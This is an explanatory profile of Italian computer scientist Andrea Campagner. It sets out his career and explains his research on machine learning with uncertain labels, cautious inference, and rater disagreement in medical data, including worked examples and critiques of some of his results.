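# Andrea Campagner: career and research in uncertain data and medical machine learning

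## Who is Andrea Campagner, and what posts has he held?

Andrea Campagner is an Italian computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca, in Milan. He studies how machine learning can handle uncertain data and how doctors make decisions with the help of machine-learning systems. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* of February 2026, he has been a tenure-track assistant professor in the university's Department of Informatics, Systems and Communication since 1 November 2025. He seems to have still held the post in October 2026, when the university's staff page, *Campagner Andrea*, listed him as "Ricercatore a tempo determinato" (fixed-term researcher), the legal category that includes Italian tenure-track posts.

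The job comes out of ReGAInS ("Reducing the Gap between Artificial Intelligence and Society"), a project the department is running from 2023 to 2027. In *Department of Excellence*, the University of Milano-Bicocca says the project aims for AI systems that are ethical, reliable, safe and sustainable, and names biomedical research and health as one of two areas for applying them. Campagner's role in the project is to work on trustworthy AI, meaning methods whose results stay correct, fair and secure even when the data are ambiguous or contain anomalies.

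He belongs to the department's Modeling Uncertainty, Decisions and Interaction (MUDI) laboratory. The MUDI Lab's *Team* page lists its professors as Federico Cabitza, Davide Ciucci and Italo Zoppis. Campagner's doctorate was supervised by Ciucci, who works on the mathematics of uncertainty, and Cabitza, who works on decisions and on how people interact with computers. Campagner has worked across both areas throughout his career.

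### Labels, raters and ground truth

Much of his research concerns a weakness in supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples paired with answers, such as medical scans with diagnoses. The measurements that describe a case, such as pixels or blood values, are its features. The answer is its label, and the person who assigns the label is a rater.

Campagner's doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning Methods for Imprecise Data and Cautious Inference* (2023), contains a compact statement of the problem. A model is a function h that takes the features x of a case and returns a predicted label h(x). A loss function l(y, h(x)) puts a number on the cost of that prediction when the correct label is y. Ideally one would choose the model with the lowest expected loss over every case that could ever turn up, but nobody can compute that figure, because nobody knows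 the distribution the cases come from. What a developer can compute is the average loss over the m examples in a training set S:

L_S(h) = (1/m) × [ l(y₁, h(x₁)) + l(y₂, h(x₂)) + … + l(yₘ, h(xₘ)) ]

Choosing the model that minimises this average is called empirical risk minimisation. This simple method provably works, as long as the candidate models are not so flexible that they could fit random data.

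Every y in that sum is a label that somebody supplied, and the formula treats each one as correct. Developers call the set of these labels the ground truth. In medicine, the labels are often less certain than that name suggests, because many are a rater's opinion. Two raters may disagree about the same scan, and a rater who is unsure usually still has to enter one answer.

Weakly supervised learning deals with labels that are incomplete, imprecise or partly missing. Campagner's example in the thesis is a photograph of an animal, half hidden or badly lit. A rater who cannot decide might tag it with the set {horse, pony, zebra}. This is a superset label, meaning that the true answer is somewhere in the set. A fuzzy label carries more information because it gives each candidate a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, say horse 1, pony 0.8, zebra 0.5 and dog 0. These degrees add up to 2.3, so they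 are not probabilities. The 0.8 means only that a pony is somewhat less plausible than a horse. The sum above cannot be calculated directly with either kind of label, because there is no single y to put into it. The program has to choose a likely label and learn a model at the same time, and each task depends on the other.

A model's output can also be imprecise, an approach Campagner calls cautious inference. A diagnostic model that cannot distinguish between two diseases with conflicting treatments might name both or abstain, so the doctor knows another test is needed.

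### Studies and posts

Campagner took his first two degrees at Milano-Bicocca, a bachelor's in computer science in July 2015 and a master's in October 2017, both with full marks and honours. The earliest paper on his CV, written with Ciucci, also dates from 2017 and is about measuring uncertainty in orthopairs. An orthopair is a pair of sets that share no members, one containing the things known to belong to a category and the other the things known not to. Anything in neither set is undecided.

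A year later he took his first job with clinical data, at Link-Up, a start-up that advised hospitals and that Deloitte Italy later bought. He worked there from November 2018 to the end of May 2019, heading a team of two data scientists and a biomedical engineer that designed databases and developed machine learning for hospitals and clinics in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. His CV omits two short jobs that he mentions on an older personal page. One was three months in early 2018 as a junior programmer at Milestone, a Milan video-game company. The other was a consultancy on machine learning and data reliability at the Galeazzi orthopaedic hospital in Milan in the second half of 2019, three years before he took up a research post there.

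He started his doctorate in 2019 and received it, with honours, from Milano-Bicocca on 27 February 2023. Ciucci was his supervisor, Cabitza his co-supervisor and Gianluigi Ciocca his tutor. The thesis has one part on learning from imprecise labels and another on cautious inference. Its two outside reviewers were Sébastien Destercke of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and Dominik Ślęzak of the University of Warsaw.

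Campagner made two three-month research visits during his doctorate. From September to December 2021 he was in Compiègne, north of Paris, at Heudiasyc, a laboratory that the CNRS shares with the local university of technology. He worked there with Thierry Denœux on formal ways of representing uncertainty and on their use in clustering, which sorts items into groups without using labels. In his thesis he thanks Denœux and the laboratory for introducing him to belief functions, which can give support to a set of answers without dividing it among the individual answers. Campagner, Ciucci and Denoeux (2022) then surveyed how belief functions relate to rough sets, Ciucci's speciality, in *Belief functions and rough sets*. A rough set describes a set by two approximations, the items certainly in it and the items possibly in it, given the features available.

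His second visit, from January to April 2022, was to Hugo Gamboa at the Fraunhofer research centre in Lisbon. There he studied time series, the kind of data an electrocardiogram produces, and how a classifier can indicate the uncertainty of its classifications. He also looked into explanations of AI output and how people work with them in medicine. He and Gamboa had already written a 2021 paper together on classifying heartbeats, whereas his joint papers with Denœux began only after his visit to Denœux.

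On 15 November 2022, shortly before his doctorate became official, Campagner became a researcher at the Galeazzi, by then the IRCCS Ospedale Galeazzi-Sant'Ambrogio. His job was to develop robust and interpretable methods to support clinical decisions, with a focus on nutrition and patient-reported outcomes (what patients say about their pain or mobility, for example). Most of this work was in projects funded by the Italian Ministry of Health. In 2024, for instance, he was responsible for the hospital's data science in I-COMET, a network project on predictive models of ageing, where he led a group that included a junior researcher and a technician. Since January 2025 he has had scientific responsibility for a project on decision support that accounts for clinical uncertainty at every stage, from designing a model to telling doctors how uncertain its output is. He was also principal data scientist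 in joint work with other institutions, including the Italian society for clinical chemistry and laboratory medicine.

He stayed involved with Milano-Bicocca throughout. From the academic year 2022/23, he taught practical classes and modules there on fuzzy systems, decision support and complex systems. From November 2023, he also collaborated on InXAID, a national research project under Cabitza on explainable AI in medical decisions.

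It is unclear whether Campagner's Galeazzi post has ended. His CV gives no end date for it and lists three of the hospital's projects from 2025 as current. The university's staff page places him at the hospital in 2022–2023 and again in 2024, but not later. The open dates on the CV are not strong evidence either way, because the CV lists one Galeazzi project as ending in December 2024 in one place and as ongoing in another.

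Campagner also holds two national habilitations, qualifications that Italy's university ministry grants to researchers whose record meets its standard for a given rank and field. A tenure-track researcher needs one for promotion to associate professor. He obtained the first, in informatics, on 15 July 2024 and the second, in information processing systems, on 13 November 2025, twelve days after he started his present job. Each is valid for twelve years.

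Three web pages give outdated titles for Campagner. *About me* on his website lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the Galeazzi, and the MUDI team page also lists him as a postdoc. The personal page that mentions the video-game job lists him as a doctoral student.

### Collaborators and venues

Campagner lists 108 publications on his CV. Cabitza co-authored 81 of them and Ciucci 36, including 13 that both co-authored. Campagner wrote the other four alone, all on the theory of what a program can learn from imprecise or incomplete data.

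Campagner's other collaborators are also split between Ciucci and Cabitza. Every paper with Denœux or Eyke Hüllermeier, a German machine-learning researcher, includes Ciucci but not Cabitza. Papers with Gamboa, Anna Carobene, Lorenzo Famiglini, Chiara Natali, Caterina Fregosi or Valerio Basile all include Cabitza but not Ciucci.

| Line of work | Co-authors (joint papers) | Typical venues (papers) |
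|---|---|---|
| Theory of uncertainty and weak labels | Ciucci (36), Denœux (4), Hüllermeier (3) | *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* (5), *Information Sciences* (5) |
| Medical data and models | Cabitza (81 across this row and the next two), Famiglini (16), Carobene (11), Gamboa (6) | *International Journal of Medical Informatics* (4), *Computers in Biology and Medicine* (4), *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making* (3) |
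| People who decide with AI advice | Natali (10), Fregosi (3) | *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2), *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* (2), the CHI conference (1) |
| Data perspectivism | Basile (1) | the AAAI conference (1) |

The rows are only approximate groupings. Famiglini, who did doctoral research in the MUDI laboratory, appears on studies of doctors as well as on medical models, and some of Ciucci's 36 papers use medical data. Carobene works in laboratory medicine, and seven of her eleven papers with Campagner are about COVID-19, most of them on applying machine learning to routine blood tests. Natali and Fregosi, also from the MUDI laboratory, work with Campagner and Cabitza on reliance, the extent to which a person follows a system's advice, whether right or wrong. Basile, a computational linguist, shares only one paper with Campagner, but it sets out perspectivism,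 the position that raters' differing labels are worth keeping and using instead of reducing them to a majority vote, as is common practice.

The 2026 entries under *Campagner, Andrea* in the university's repository depart a little from this pattern. They include a position paper on AI in liver medicine and a study of rehabilitation patients, both written without Cabitza or Ciucci. Another paper, written with Ciucci, is about causal reasoning in large language models, a subject that isn't in any title on his CV.

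He also edits for several of the journals he writes for. He joined the editorial board of the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2021, and in 2024 he became an associate editor both there and at *Soft Computing*. He has been an editor at *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making* since October 2023. In January 2025 he became an area editor of the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, whose editor-in-chief is Denœux.

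### Awards and societies

His best-known prize is the 2023 dissertation award of EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, which came with €1,500 and an invited lecture at the association's 2024 conference in Santiago de Compostela. According to EurAI's *Dissertation Award* page, a jury of 14 academics considered 24 theses from 11 countries. The page highlights his algorithm for learning from imprecise labels and his method for selecting features. On the awards page of his website, Campagner calls his thesis "the best PhD thesis on Artificial Intelligence in Europe", which goes further than EurAI's wording. The jury considered only theses nominated by their supervisors, and EurAI's rules also require the author to belong to a member society.

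Campagner describes some of his smaller awards differently on his CV and his website. On the CV he lists an Early Career Researcher Award from the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* in October 2022, but on the website he lists himself as the runner-up. The website is probably right, since people seldom understate their own awards. That month he also won a paper award with Ciucci and Denœux at BELIEF 2022, a conference on belief functions. It was one of several, and first place went to Tuan-Anh Vu, as the French laboratory LGI2A reported in *IJAR best paper award for Tuan-Anh Vu at BELIEF 2022*. He lists his award from a 2021 medical informatics conference as "Best Student Paper" on the CV and "Best Presenter" on the website.

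Campagner's CV lists the Gary Marsden award of April 2023 as a $1,500 grant in connection with a paper on AI-supported decisions. ACM SIGCHI, in *Gary Marsden Travel Awards*, says the scheme helps students, early-career researchers and people short of funds attend its conferences. The best-paper award from the 2024 World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence reflects the work itself more directly. Campagner, Cabitza, Fregosi and Natali received it for a study of how misleading explanations affect the accuracy of people who decide with AI.

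Campagner's main role in learned societies is with the International Rough Set Society, which he joined in 2020. Its members elected him secretary with every vote cast, according to *Executive Board election 2024 results* (Yao, Cornelis and Sosnowski, 2025). That announcement gives his term as 2025/26, but his CV lists it as running to 2027. Ciucci became chair of the society's advisory committee at the same election. Campagner was programme chair of the International Joint Conference on Rough Sets in Kraków in 2023. He has also organised meetings on his other subjects, including a 2022 session on data perspectivism and tutorials in 2023 and 2025 on how to measure people's reliance on AI.

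## What did his doctoral research establish about learning from uncertain labels?

Campagner's thesis collects twelve articles. In the first half, he tries to overcome the problem of imprecise labels. The second half covers cautious inference, where he considers imprecise predictions useful because they can show when a model is uncertain.

### The simplest reading of ambiguous labels

A program that learns from superset labels such as {horse, pony, zebra} has to work out which candidate is right. Campagner, Ciucci and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Rough Set-based Feature Selection for Weakly Labeled Data*, apply Occam's razor by assuming that the most plausible way to settle a dataset's ambiguous labels is the one that the fewest features can explain. They make this idea precise with rough sets.

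In rough set theory, a program cannot tell two examples apart if they have the same values on every feature it uses. Suppose a hospital records only whether each patient has a fever and whether they have a cough. The program can then sort the patients into at most four groups. If all the patients with both symptoms have flu, that group is in the lower approximation of the set of flu patients, which contains the cases that are certainly in the set. The upper approximation also includes any group where only some patients have flu.

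Recording more features splits the groups further, and dropping features merges them. A reduct is a set of features that keeps examples with different labels in different groups and has none to spare, so that dropping any one of them would mix the labels. When some labels are ambiguous, each way of settling them has its own reducts. Campagner and his co-authors look for the smallest reduct across all of these readings. They illustrate this with six examples, four features and two classes, 0 and 1:

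| Example | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| x5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

Three labels are ambiguous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to resolve them. Feature a4 is 0 for x1, x3 and x6. Since x1 and x3 certainly have label 0, a4 can determine the labels only if x6 also has label 0. Feature a4 is 1 for x2, x4 and x5, and x5 certainly has label 1, so x2 and x4 would also need label 1. No other single feature can determine the labels, because a1 has the same value for all six examples, a2 has the same value for x3 and x5, and a3 has the same value for x1 and x5. The method therefore selects x2 = 1, x4 = 1 and x6 = 0.

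Features a2 and a3 together fit a different labelling, in which x2 and x4 are 0 and x6 is 1. This labelling reverses the label of every ambiguous example and is also consistent with the table. The only reason to reject it is that it needs two features instead of one.

Finding the smallest reduct this way is very slow. Thirty labels with two candidates each allow more than a billion readings, and the program must find the smallest reduct for each one. That problem is itself NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Campagner and colleagues tried an exhaustive search on the Iris dataset, which has only 150 flowers and four measurements of each. The search took a minute when each wrong label had a 5% chance of being listed alongside the true one, and 93 minutes when the chance was 10%.

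Their faster method uses entropy, a measure that is zero when every group has a single label and rises as labels mix. In each group, the program resolves the ambiguous labels to give the lowest entropy, without having to list all the readings. It starts with every feature and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves entropy lowest, stopping when any further removal would raise entropy above its starting level. This took a fraction of a second on Iris. The method can miss the smallest reduct, but it did so only once in the experiments.

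Campagner and his co-authors compared their rough-set method with DELIN, then the leading way to reduce the number of features when labels are ambiguous. DELIN builds new features by combining the old ones, and it assumes that the data follow a normal distribution. The rough-set method keeps a selection of the original features, which are easier to interpret, and makes no such assumption. A simple classifier was more accurate with the rough-set features than with DELIN's on six of eight datasets. On the wine dataset with 25% ambiguity, for instance, its accuracy was 79% with the rough-set features and 71% with DELIN's. DELIN was slightly ahead on breast cancer data, and the two tied on the eighth dataset.

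The authors report a p-value of 0.001 for the overall difference, which overstates the evidence. They counted three levels of ambiguity for each dataset as separate results, although all three come from the same data. With one averaged result per dataset, the same test gives a p-value of roughly 0.06. The authors advise caution because their method needs numerical features cut into categories, while DELIN needs numbers. They also made DELIN build as many features as their method had selected, which may not have suited DELIN.

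Campagner and Ciucci extended the approach to fuzzy labels the same year. They then used a genetic algorithm to search more widely (Campagner and Ciucci, 2022). The algorithm keeps a population of candidate feature sets and recombines the better ones.

### How many examples do fuzzy labels require?

A program can measure a prediction's error against a fuzzy label by subtracting the prediction's degree of possibility from 1. For a photograph labelled horse 1, pony 0.8 and zebra 0.5, predicting "pony" gives an error of 0.2 and predicting "dog" gives an error of 1. The average over the training set is the model's fuzzy error. The true error, which matters in practice, is the share of new cases the model gets wrong. Researchers can use learning theory to calculate how many examples are enough to make it likely that the two errors are close.

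Campagner works through a numerical example with ten classes, ten features and linear models. The true label has degree 1 in at least 95% of cases. Any particular wrong label has a degree above 0 in at most 10% of cases and a degree of 1 in at most 5%. The goal is a 95% chance that the fuzzy error is within 0.1 of the true error.

| Assumption | Sufficient training examples |
|---|---|
| As above | 16,380 |
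| The true label always has degree 1 | 13,826 |
| In addition, some linear model makes no errors | 1,031 |

The second figure is lower because only wrong labels that also have degree 1 can then cause the program to err. The much larger drop to 1,031 comes mainly from assuming a perfect linear model rather than from the labels. Few real problems have such a model, but when one exists, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the precision required instead of with its square. This reduces the number by a factor of about ten when the tolerance is 0.1.

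The first two figures rest on a theorem whose conclusion is too strong. It implies that, with enough examples, the gap between the true error and the fuzzy error becomes arbitrarily small. But if a model is always right and the rater, in 5% of cases, gives the true label a degree near 0 and a wrong label a degree of 1, the true error is zero while the fuzzy error stays near 5% however many examples there are. The proof wrongly absorbs a fixed term for label quality into a term that shrinks as the data grow. The figures still show how much a perfect model would help, but they aren't a sound basis for planning a dataset.

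Campagner also found practical drawbacks in the two main existing approaches. One classifies a new case by the labels of its nearest neighbours, and the bound on its error grows exponentially with the number of features. The other looks for the model that best fits the most favourable reading of the labels, which is computationally hard even with two classes and linear models.

### Random resampling-based learning

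Campagner's alternative is random resampling-based learning (RRL), which adapts the random forest, a popular method that trains many models on random samples and lets them vote. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the training examples, allowing repeats.
2. For each example in the sample, pick a random threshold between 0 and 1 and discard every label whose degree is below it.
3. Choose one of the remaining labels, with equal chances.
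4. Train an ordinary model on these single labels.
5. Repeat the process many times and let the models vote.

The thesis has a general formula for the chance of choosing each label in steps 2 and 3. For the photograph labelled horse 1, pony 0.8 and zebra 0.5, the calculation goes like this:

| Threshold | Labels left | Horse | Pony | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | horse, pony, zebra | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
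| 0.5 to 0.8 | horse, pony | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | horse | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

For example, the threshold has a 50% chance of falling in the first range, and that chance is split equally among the three labels. The photograph therefore enters training as a horse about half the time, as a pony a third of the time and as a zebra a sixth of the time. Each model learns from definite labels, and the rater's doubt appears as differences between the models' training sets.

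RRL is fast whenever the underlying model is fast to train. Campagner proved that its error falls exponentially as the number of models grows, if each model is wrong less than half the time and their errors are independent. He acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption. Another of his guarantees for RRL relies on the faulty theorem about fuzzy error, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

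He compared seven algorithms on 29 standard datasets and five medical ones. For the standard datasets, he artificially blurred the precise labels before training and scored the results against the originals. RRL had the highest average accuracy and the best average rank. It was significantly better than every other method except DELIN, which this time could choose how many features to build. RRL and DELIN took about the same time to run. The prize notice for the thesis, EurAI's *Andrea Campagner*, says RRL has "superior performance compared to existing methods", which is true of the averages but too strong for the comparison with DELIN.

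The medical results have a more serious limit because the models were probably tested on the easier cases. Eleven raters had labelled one dataset of cells, twelve had labelled knee scans and two specialists had labelled spine cases. Campagner trained the models on the conflicting labels, but he had no independent record of the right answers, so he tested them only on cases where all the raters agreed. In the COVID-19 data he used only patients whose swab and imaging results matched, and in the surgery data only cases that the single rater had not marked as uncertain. The benchmark therefore gives little idea of how well RRL performs on cases where experts disagree, which fuzzy labels are meant for.

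All seven algorithms are available in scikit-weak, a Python library that Campagner wrote with Ciucci, Hüllermeier and Julian Lienen. The library also includes the rough-set feature selector, which picks one reduct at random when it finds several. Other chapters of the thesis apply related methods to conflicting labels on cell images and to natural variation in blood values, work he did with Cabitza. He later presented RRL and its theory in the journal article *Learning from fuzzy labels* (Campagner, 2024).

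### Predictions that leave room for doubt

The second half of the thesis is mostly about two methods of cautious inference, three-way decision and conformal prediction. Both can turn an existing model's single answers into more cautious ones.

In three-way decision, a program can accept an answer, reject it or leave it open, depending on the penalty for each choice. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1 and another test has a penalty of 0.2. The program should then commit to a diagnosis only if it is at least 80% sure, because below that level the expected penalty for an error is more than 0.2. With several diseases, it can compare sets of diagnoses in the same way and return the set with the lowest expected penalty. The results are only as good as the model's probabilities, and someone has to set the penalties.

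In conformal prediction, the user chooses an acceptable error rate, say 5%, instead of setting penalties for mistakes. The program sets aside some cases with known diagnoses and scores how unusual each one is, for example by how little probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. For a new patient, it tries every diagnosis and calculates the score the patient would have if that diagnosis were correct. It discards a diagnosis if fewer than about 5% of the known cases are at least that unusual. The remaining set will include the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time on average, as long as new patients resemble the earlier ones. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets will then be large and of little use to a doctor.

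Researchers had mostly studied these methods separately, with those in decision theory focusing on costs and those in conformal prediction on keeping the sets small. Campagner found conditions under which the two methods are equivalent, and did the same for three-way decision and selective prediction, in which a model gives either one answer or none. He then used three-way decision to design a new unusualness score for conformal prediction, which offers a way to account for costs in a method with a guaranteed error rate. He also extended conformal prediction to weakly supervised data.

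Another chapter is about combining several cautious models, for instance when a patient's data come from different sensors. If two models each include the right answer 95% of the time, the answers they share might include it only 90% of the time, because the models may fail on different patients. The guarantee for the combination depends on how their failures are related. Campagner analysed this with copulas, functions that describe how quantities vary together, and tested the combined models on time series. He concluded that combining models this way can make predictions more robust.

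This research does not show that doctors decide better when a program names two diseases instead of one. The thesis includes a pilot user study on a real medical problem, which Campagner describes as only an initial step. He notes that researchers had rarely evaluated such predictions with real users and had not yet tested whether they reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's advice too readily. In his EurAI prize lecture, he planned to discuss conformal prediction and safer decisions by people working with AI, according to ECAI 2024's *Dissertation Award Talk* (2024).

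### Credal learning and missing data

After the doctorate, Campagner moved to a more general kind of label. A doctor may be confident that one disease is more likely than another without being able to give a probability for either. *Credal Learning* (Campagner, 2023) represents such a judgement as a credal set, the set of all probability distributions compatible with the rater's beliefs. Superset and fuzzy labels are special cases.

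Two quantities describe how good these labels are. The ambiguity α is the average width of the sets, and the calibration error η is the average distance between a set and the true probabilities. A rater can bring η down to zero by allowing every possible distribution, but α is then as large as it can be. Campagner proved that the expected gap between a model's true error and its error on the credal labels is at most

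2R + L(η + α)

where R measures how easily the models fit random noise and L how sharply the cost of a prediction responds to small changes. For well-behaved models R shrinks as the data grow, but η and α do not. This bound therefore avoids the mistake in the earlier theorem on fuzzy labels: more examples cannot make up for poor ones.

A program still needs to calculate a single loss from each credal label. Suppose a rater puts the probability of a disease between 0.6 and 0.9, and the loss is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the true probability. An optimistic rule uses the most favourable value in the range, so any prediction from 0.6 to 0.9 has zero loss. A pessimistic rule uses the least favourable value, so a prediction of 0.7 has a loss of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Campagner's trade-off risk minimisation averages the two losses, which gives 0.02 here. He showed that,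 for any given model, this average gives the lowest upper bound on the true error among a large class of rules.

The optimistic rule is fast to compute for most of the label types people use. The trade-off rule can be slow because it also requires finding the worst case, which can be NP-hard. It is practical when there are few classes and the credal sets have a suitable form. The paper has no experiments, so it remains unclear whether the better bound leads to better models.

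In *Missing but not Missed*, Campagner (2025) studies missing feature values rather than uncertain labels. Medical records often have gaps, and developers usually fill them in before training a model, which is called imputation. A model can still learn properly from the filled-in data if it meets a condition Campagner calls noise risk stability. This requires the model's error on the filled-in data to be close to its error on the real data whenever the filled-in values are close to the real ones. Under a common assumption, the condition is also necessary. Many standard models meet it, including linear models whose weights stay within fixed limits.

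Good filled-in values are harder to guarantee. The simplest method replaces each missing value with the feature's average, and the resulting noise never disappears, however large the dataset. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other features. Its noise can disappear as the dataset grows, but only if those features predict the missing one. Campagner also showed that some models can tolerate persistent noise if training penalises large weights more heavily as the dataset grows. The measured error then becomes a reliable estimate of the true error, but both may be high.

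He illustrated the theory with simulated data. When the ten features were independent, filling in missing values with averages worked as well as regression imputation, since the other features gave no information about a missing value. When he generated some features from others, regression imputation was more accurate on average, in several cases significantly so. His formula closely predicted the error of filling in averages but overestimated the error of regression imputation at every sample size.

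## What has he worked out with Federico Cabitza about medical data and ground truth?

Federico Cabitza studied computer engineering at the Polytechnic of Milan and took a doctorate in computer science at Milano-Bicocca in 2007. He then worked part-time as an analyst on hospital systems, including one for managing chemotherapy, before moving into medical AI. According to his curriculum vitae, he has been an associate professor since 2018 and head of the MUDI laboratory since 2019.

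Campagner's earliest listed papers with Cabitza are four from 2019, the year Campagner began his doctorate. Ciucci co-wrote all four, and two are about three-way decision. From 2020 Campagner and Cabitza also published without Ciucci, often with clinicians, and took up the more basic problem that doctors' labelling errors distort both what a model learns and its test scores.

### How far radiologists agree

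In *As if sand were stone* (2020), Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza asked 13 radiologists at the Galeazzi hospital to read 417 knee MRI scans from a public Stanford dataset. Working separately, they decided whether each scan showed a torn cruciate ligament and whether it showed a torn meniscus, and rated their confidence on a six-point scale. On average, they matched Stanford's labels 81% of the time.

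The raw agreement between radiologists was 82%, but some of that was luck, since two people who answer yes or no at random will agree on half the cases. A common measure called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the knee scans it was 0.63, which implies about 51% agreement by chance.

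Kappa estimates how often raters would agree by luck from how often they use each answer. Campagner and Cabitza's "degree of weighted concordance" takes account of how sure the raters were. They had introduced it earlier that year, with a larger group, in *The elephant in the machine*. The measure compares every pair of raters on every case. A pair that disagrees scores 0. A pair that agrees scores the product of their two confidence levels, multiplied by the probability that their shared answer is right. Suppose two radiologists agree on a tear, each with an adjusted confidence of 0.9. If each is right 81% of the time and their errors are independent, their shared answer is right with probability 0.81² / (0.81² + 0.19²), or about 0.95. The pair scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77.

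The average over all pairs and scans was 0.57. Cabitza and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that raters in medicine should truly agree on at least two-thirds of cases, and these specialists fell short.

The measure depends on whether confident raters are more often right and on how accurate each rater is, both of which are hard to know. Among the 13 radiologists, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.43 and not statistically significant, so an overconfident group could look more reliable than it is. Nobody can check a rater's accuracy directly without a trusted reference. The authors suggest comparing each rater with the majority of the others, but here that gave an average accuracy of 87% instead of 81%. They dismiss the difference as not significant (p = 0.68), although their confidence intervals, 80–82% and 86–88%, do not overlap. The test would give that p-value with only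 13 observations on each side, one per radiologist, but the study had thousands of readings. Comparing raters with the majority therefore probably overstates the raters' accuracy.

An example in the paper shows how imperfect labels affect testing. A model agrees with its test labels 96% of the time, and those labels are the majority votes of three radiologists who are each right 89% of the time. If the radiologists err independently, the majority is right in 96.6% of cases. On a yes-or-no question, the model is right when it matches a correct label or departs from a wrong one:

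0.96 × 0.966 + 0.04 × 0.034 = 0.93

With three average radiologists, the result falls to 87%. The paper wrongly presents these figures as the most the model could achieve. The calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent of the labels' errors. If the model mostly differs from the labels where they are wrong, the first model's real accuracy could be as high as 99%. The test score alone cannot show whether the errors are independent.

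A majority vote is more likely to be correct with more raters. If each rater is right 81% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 91% of the time with three raters, 95% with five and 97% with seven. The paper's recommendation varies between 7, 9 and 10 raters. It is sensible to use more raters than this calculation suggests, because a scan that is hard for one radiologist is usually hard for the others too. In the knee study, majority labels were less accurate than the formula for independent raters predicted.

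### Eleven opinions on the same cell

When experts disagree, a developer still has to decide what to train the model on. Campagner, Ciucci and colleagues compared ways to make that decision in *Ground truthing from multi-rater labeling with three-way decision and possibility theory* (2021). Two co-authors, Carl-Magnus Svensson and Marc Thilo Figge, had already studied disagreement about tumour cells in the blood. Their images are probably the ones in the 2021 paper, which also had a cell dataset with 11 raters.

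In the earlier study, *Automated Classification of Circulating Tumor Cells and the Impact of Interobsever Variability* (2015), Svensson, Hübler and Figge showed 617 small microscope images to 11 people, some experts and some new to the task. Each person had to say whether the object in the centre was a tumour cell. On average, any two people agreed on 85% of the images, but all 11 agreed on only 365, or 59%. The number of tumour cells each person found ranged from 221 to 354. Two people found far fewer than most because they answered "no" whenever they were unsure, although everyone had received the same instructions.

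Two kinds of model, each trained and tested on one person's labels at a time, averaged 86% accuracy. This was almost the same as the agreement between people, and Svensson and colleagues concluded that ambiguous labels were limiting the models' scores.

When 11 raters split 6–5 on an image, a majority vote gives it the same label as an image on which all 11 agreed. Campagner and colleagues call any procedure that combines several raters' labels a reduction, and they proposed three that can preserve some of the uncertainty. One uses probabilities, turning a 6–5 split into 0.55 for one answer and 0.45 for the other. Another uses three-way decision, which can leave both answers open, and the third uses possibility theory, the basis of fuzzy labels. They designed two learning algorithms for such labels. In experiments on medical and artificial data, label quality strongly affected the models'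 performance, and the new algorithms performed better on uncertain labels than existing methods did.

### Data perspectivism

Campagner and Cabitza then joined Valerio Basile and Michael Fell, both at the University of Turin, who faced the same problem with language. People often disagree about whether a post is hate speech, for instance, and their backgrounds may explain why. The four researchers argued in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile et al., 2021) that developers should treat such disagreement as information. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a later version at the AAAI conference in 2023.

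The position, data perspectivism, has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, developers gather many opinions and reduce them to one label per case, for example by giving more weight to reliable raters or by having experts talk until they agree. In the strong form, they keep all the labels when they train or test the model.

The difference matters during training. Take the image that split the raters 6–5. If the developer keeps only the majority label, training pushes the model towards complete certainty that the object is a tumour cell. If p is the probability the model gives to "tumour cell", a common loss function that uses all the votes is

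−(6/11) log p − (5/11) log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest when p = 6/11, so training pushes the model towards about 55%. Another strong method trains a model to predict both each rater's answer and the majority answer.

The boundary between the strong and weak forms is not always clear. Basile and colleagues describe copying each example once for every vote it received as the easiest strong method, but their summary table lists it as weak.

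They extend the argument to medicine because doctors also disagree about tasks that seem objective. They cite kappas of .25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, .29 for detecting ischaemia in recordings of brain activity and .23 for detecting phase lag in electrocardiograms. These figures are low, but they don't show how often the doctors gave different answers, because kappa exaggerates disagreement when a finding is rare. If two doctors each report a finding in 10% of recordings and agree on 87% of all recordings, their kappa is only about .28.

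For questions with two possible answers, the authors advise using at least 12 raters, enough for a statistically significant majority. Twelve is the smallest panel in which a majority is significant at the usual 5% level when two raters dissent. In one of the weak methods they describe, developers discard any case without a significant majority, which could remove many of the cases on which a doctor would most want help. At least nine of the 11 raters agreed on 502 of the tumour-cell images, so requiring nine votes would discard nearly a fifth of the set.

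Basile and colleagues raise three objections to their own approach:

- Many raters cost time and money, especially in medicine.
- Most learning algorithms expect one label per case.
- Testing is harder without a single set of correct answers.

Copying examples largely answers the second objection, because ordinary algorithms can then use the data, but it doesn't reduce the cost. For testing, the authors mention using only cases where an overwhelming majority of raters agreed, as Campagner and his co-authors had done in 2021, or comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of votes. The first option leaves out the hard cases, and the second rewards a model for reproducing the raters' opinions, including their mistakes.

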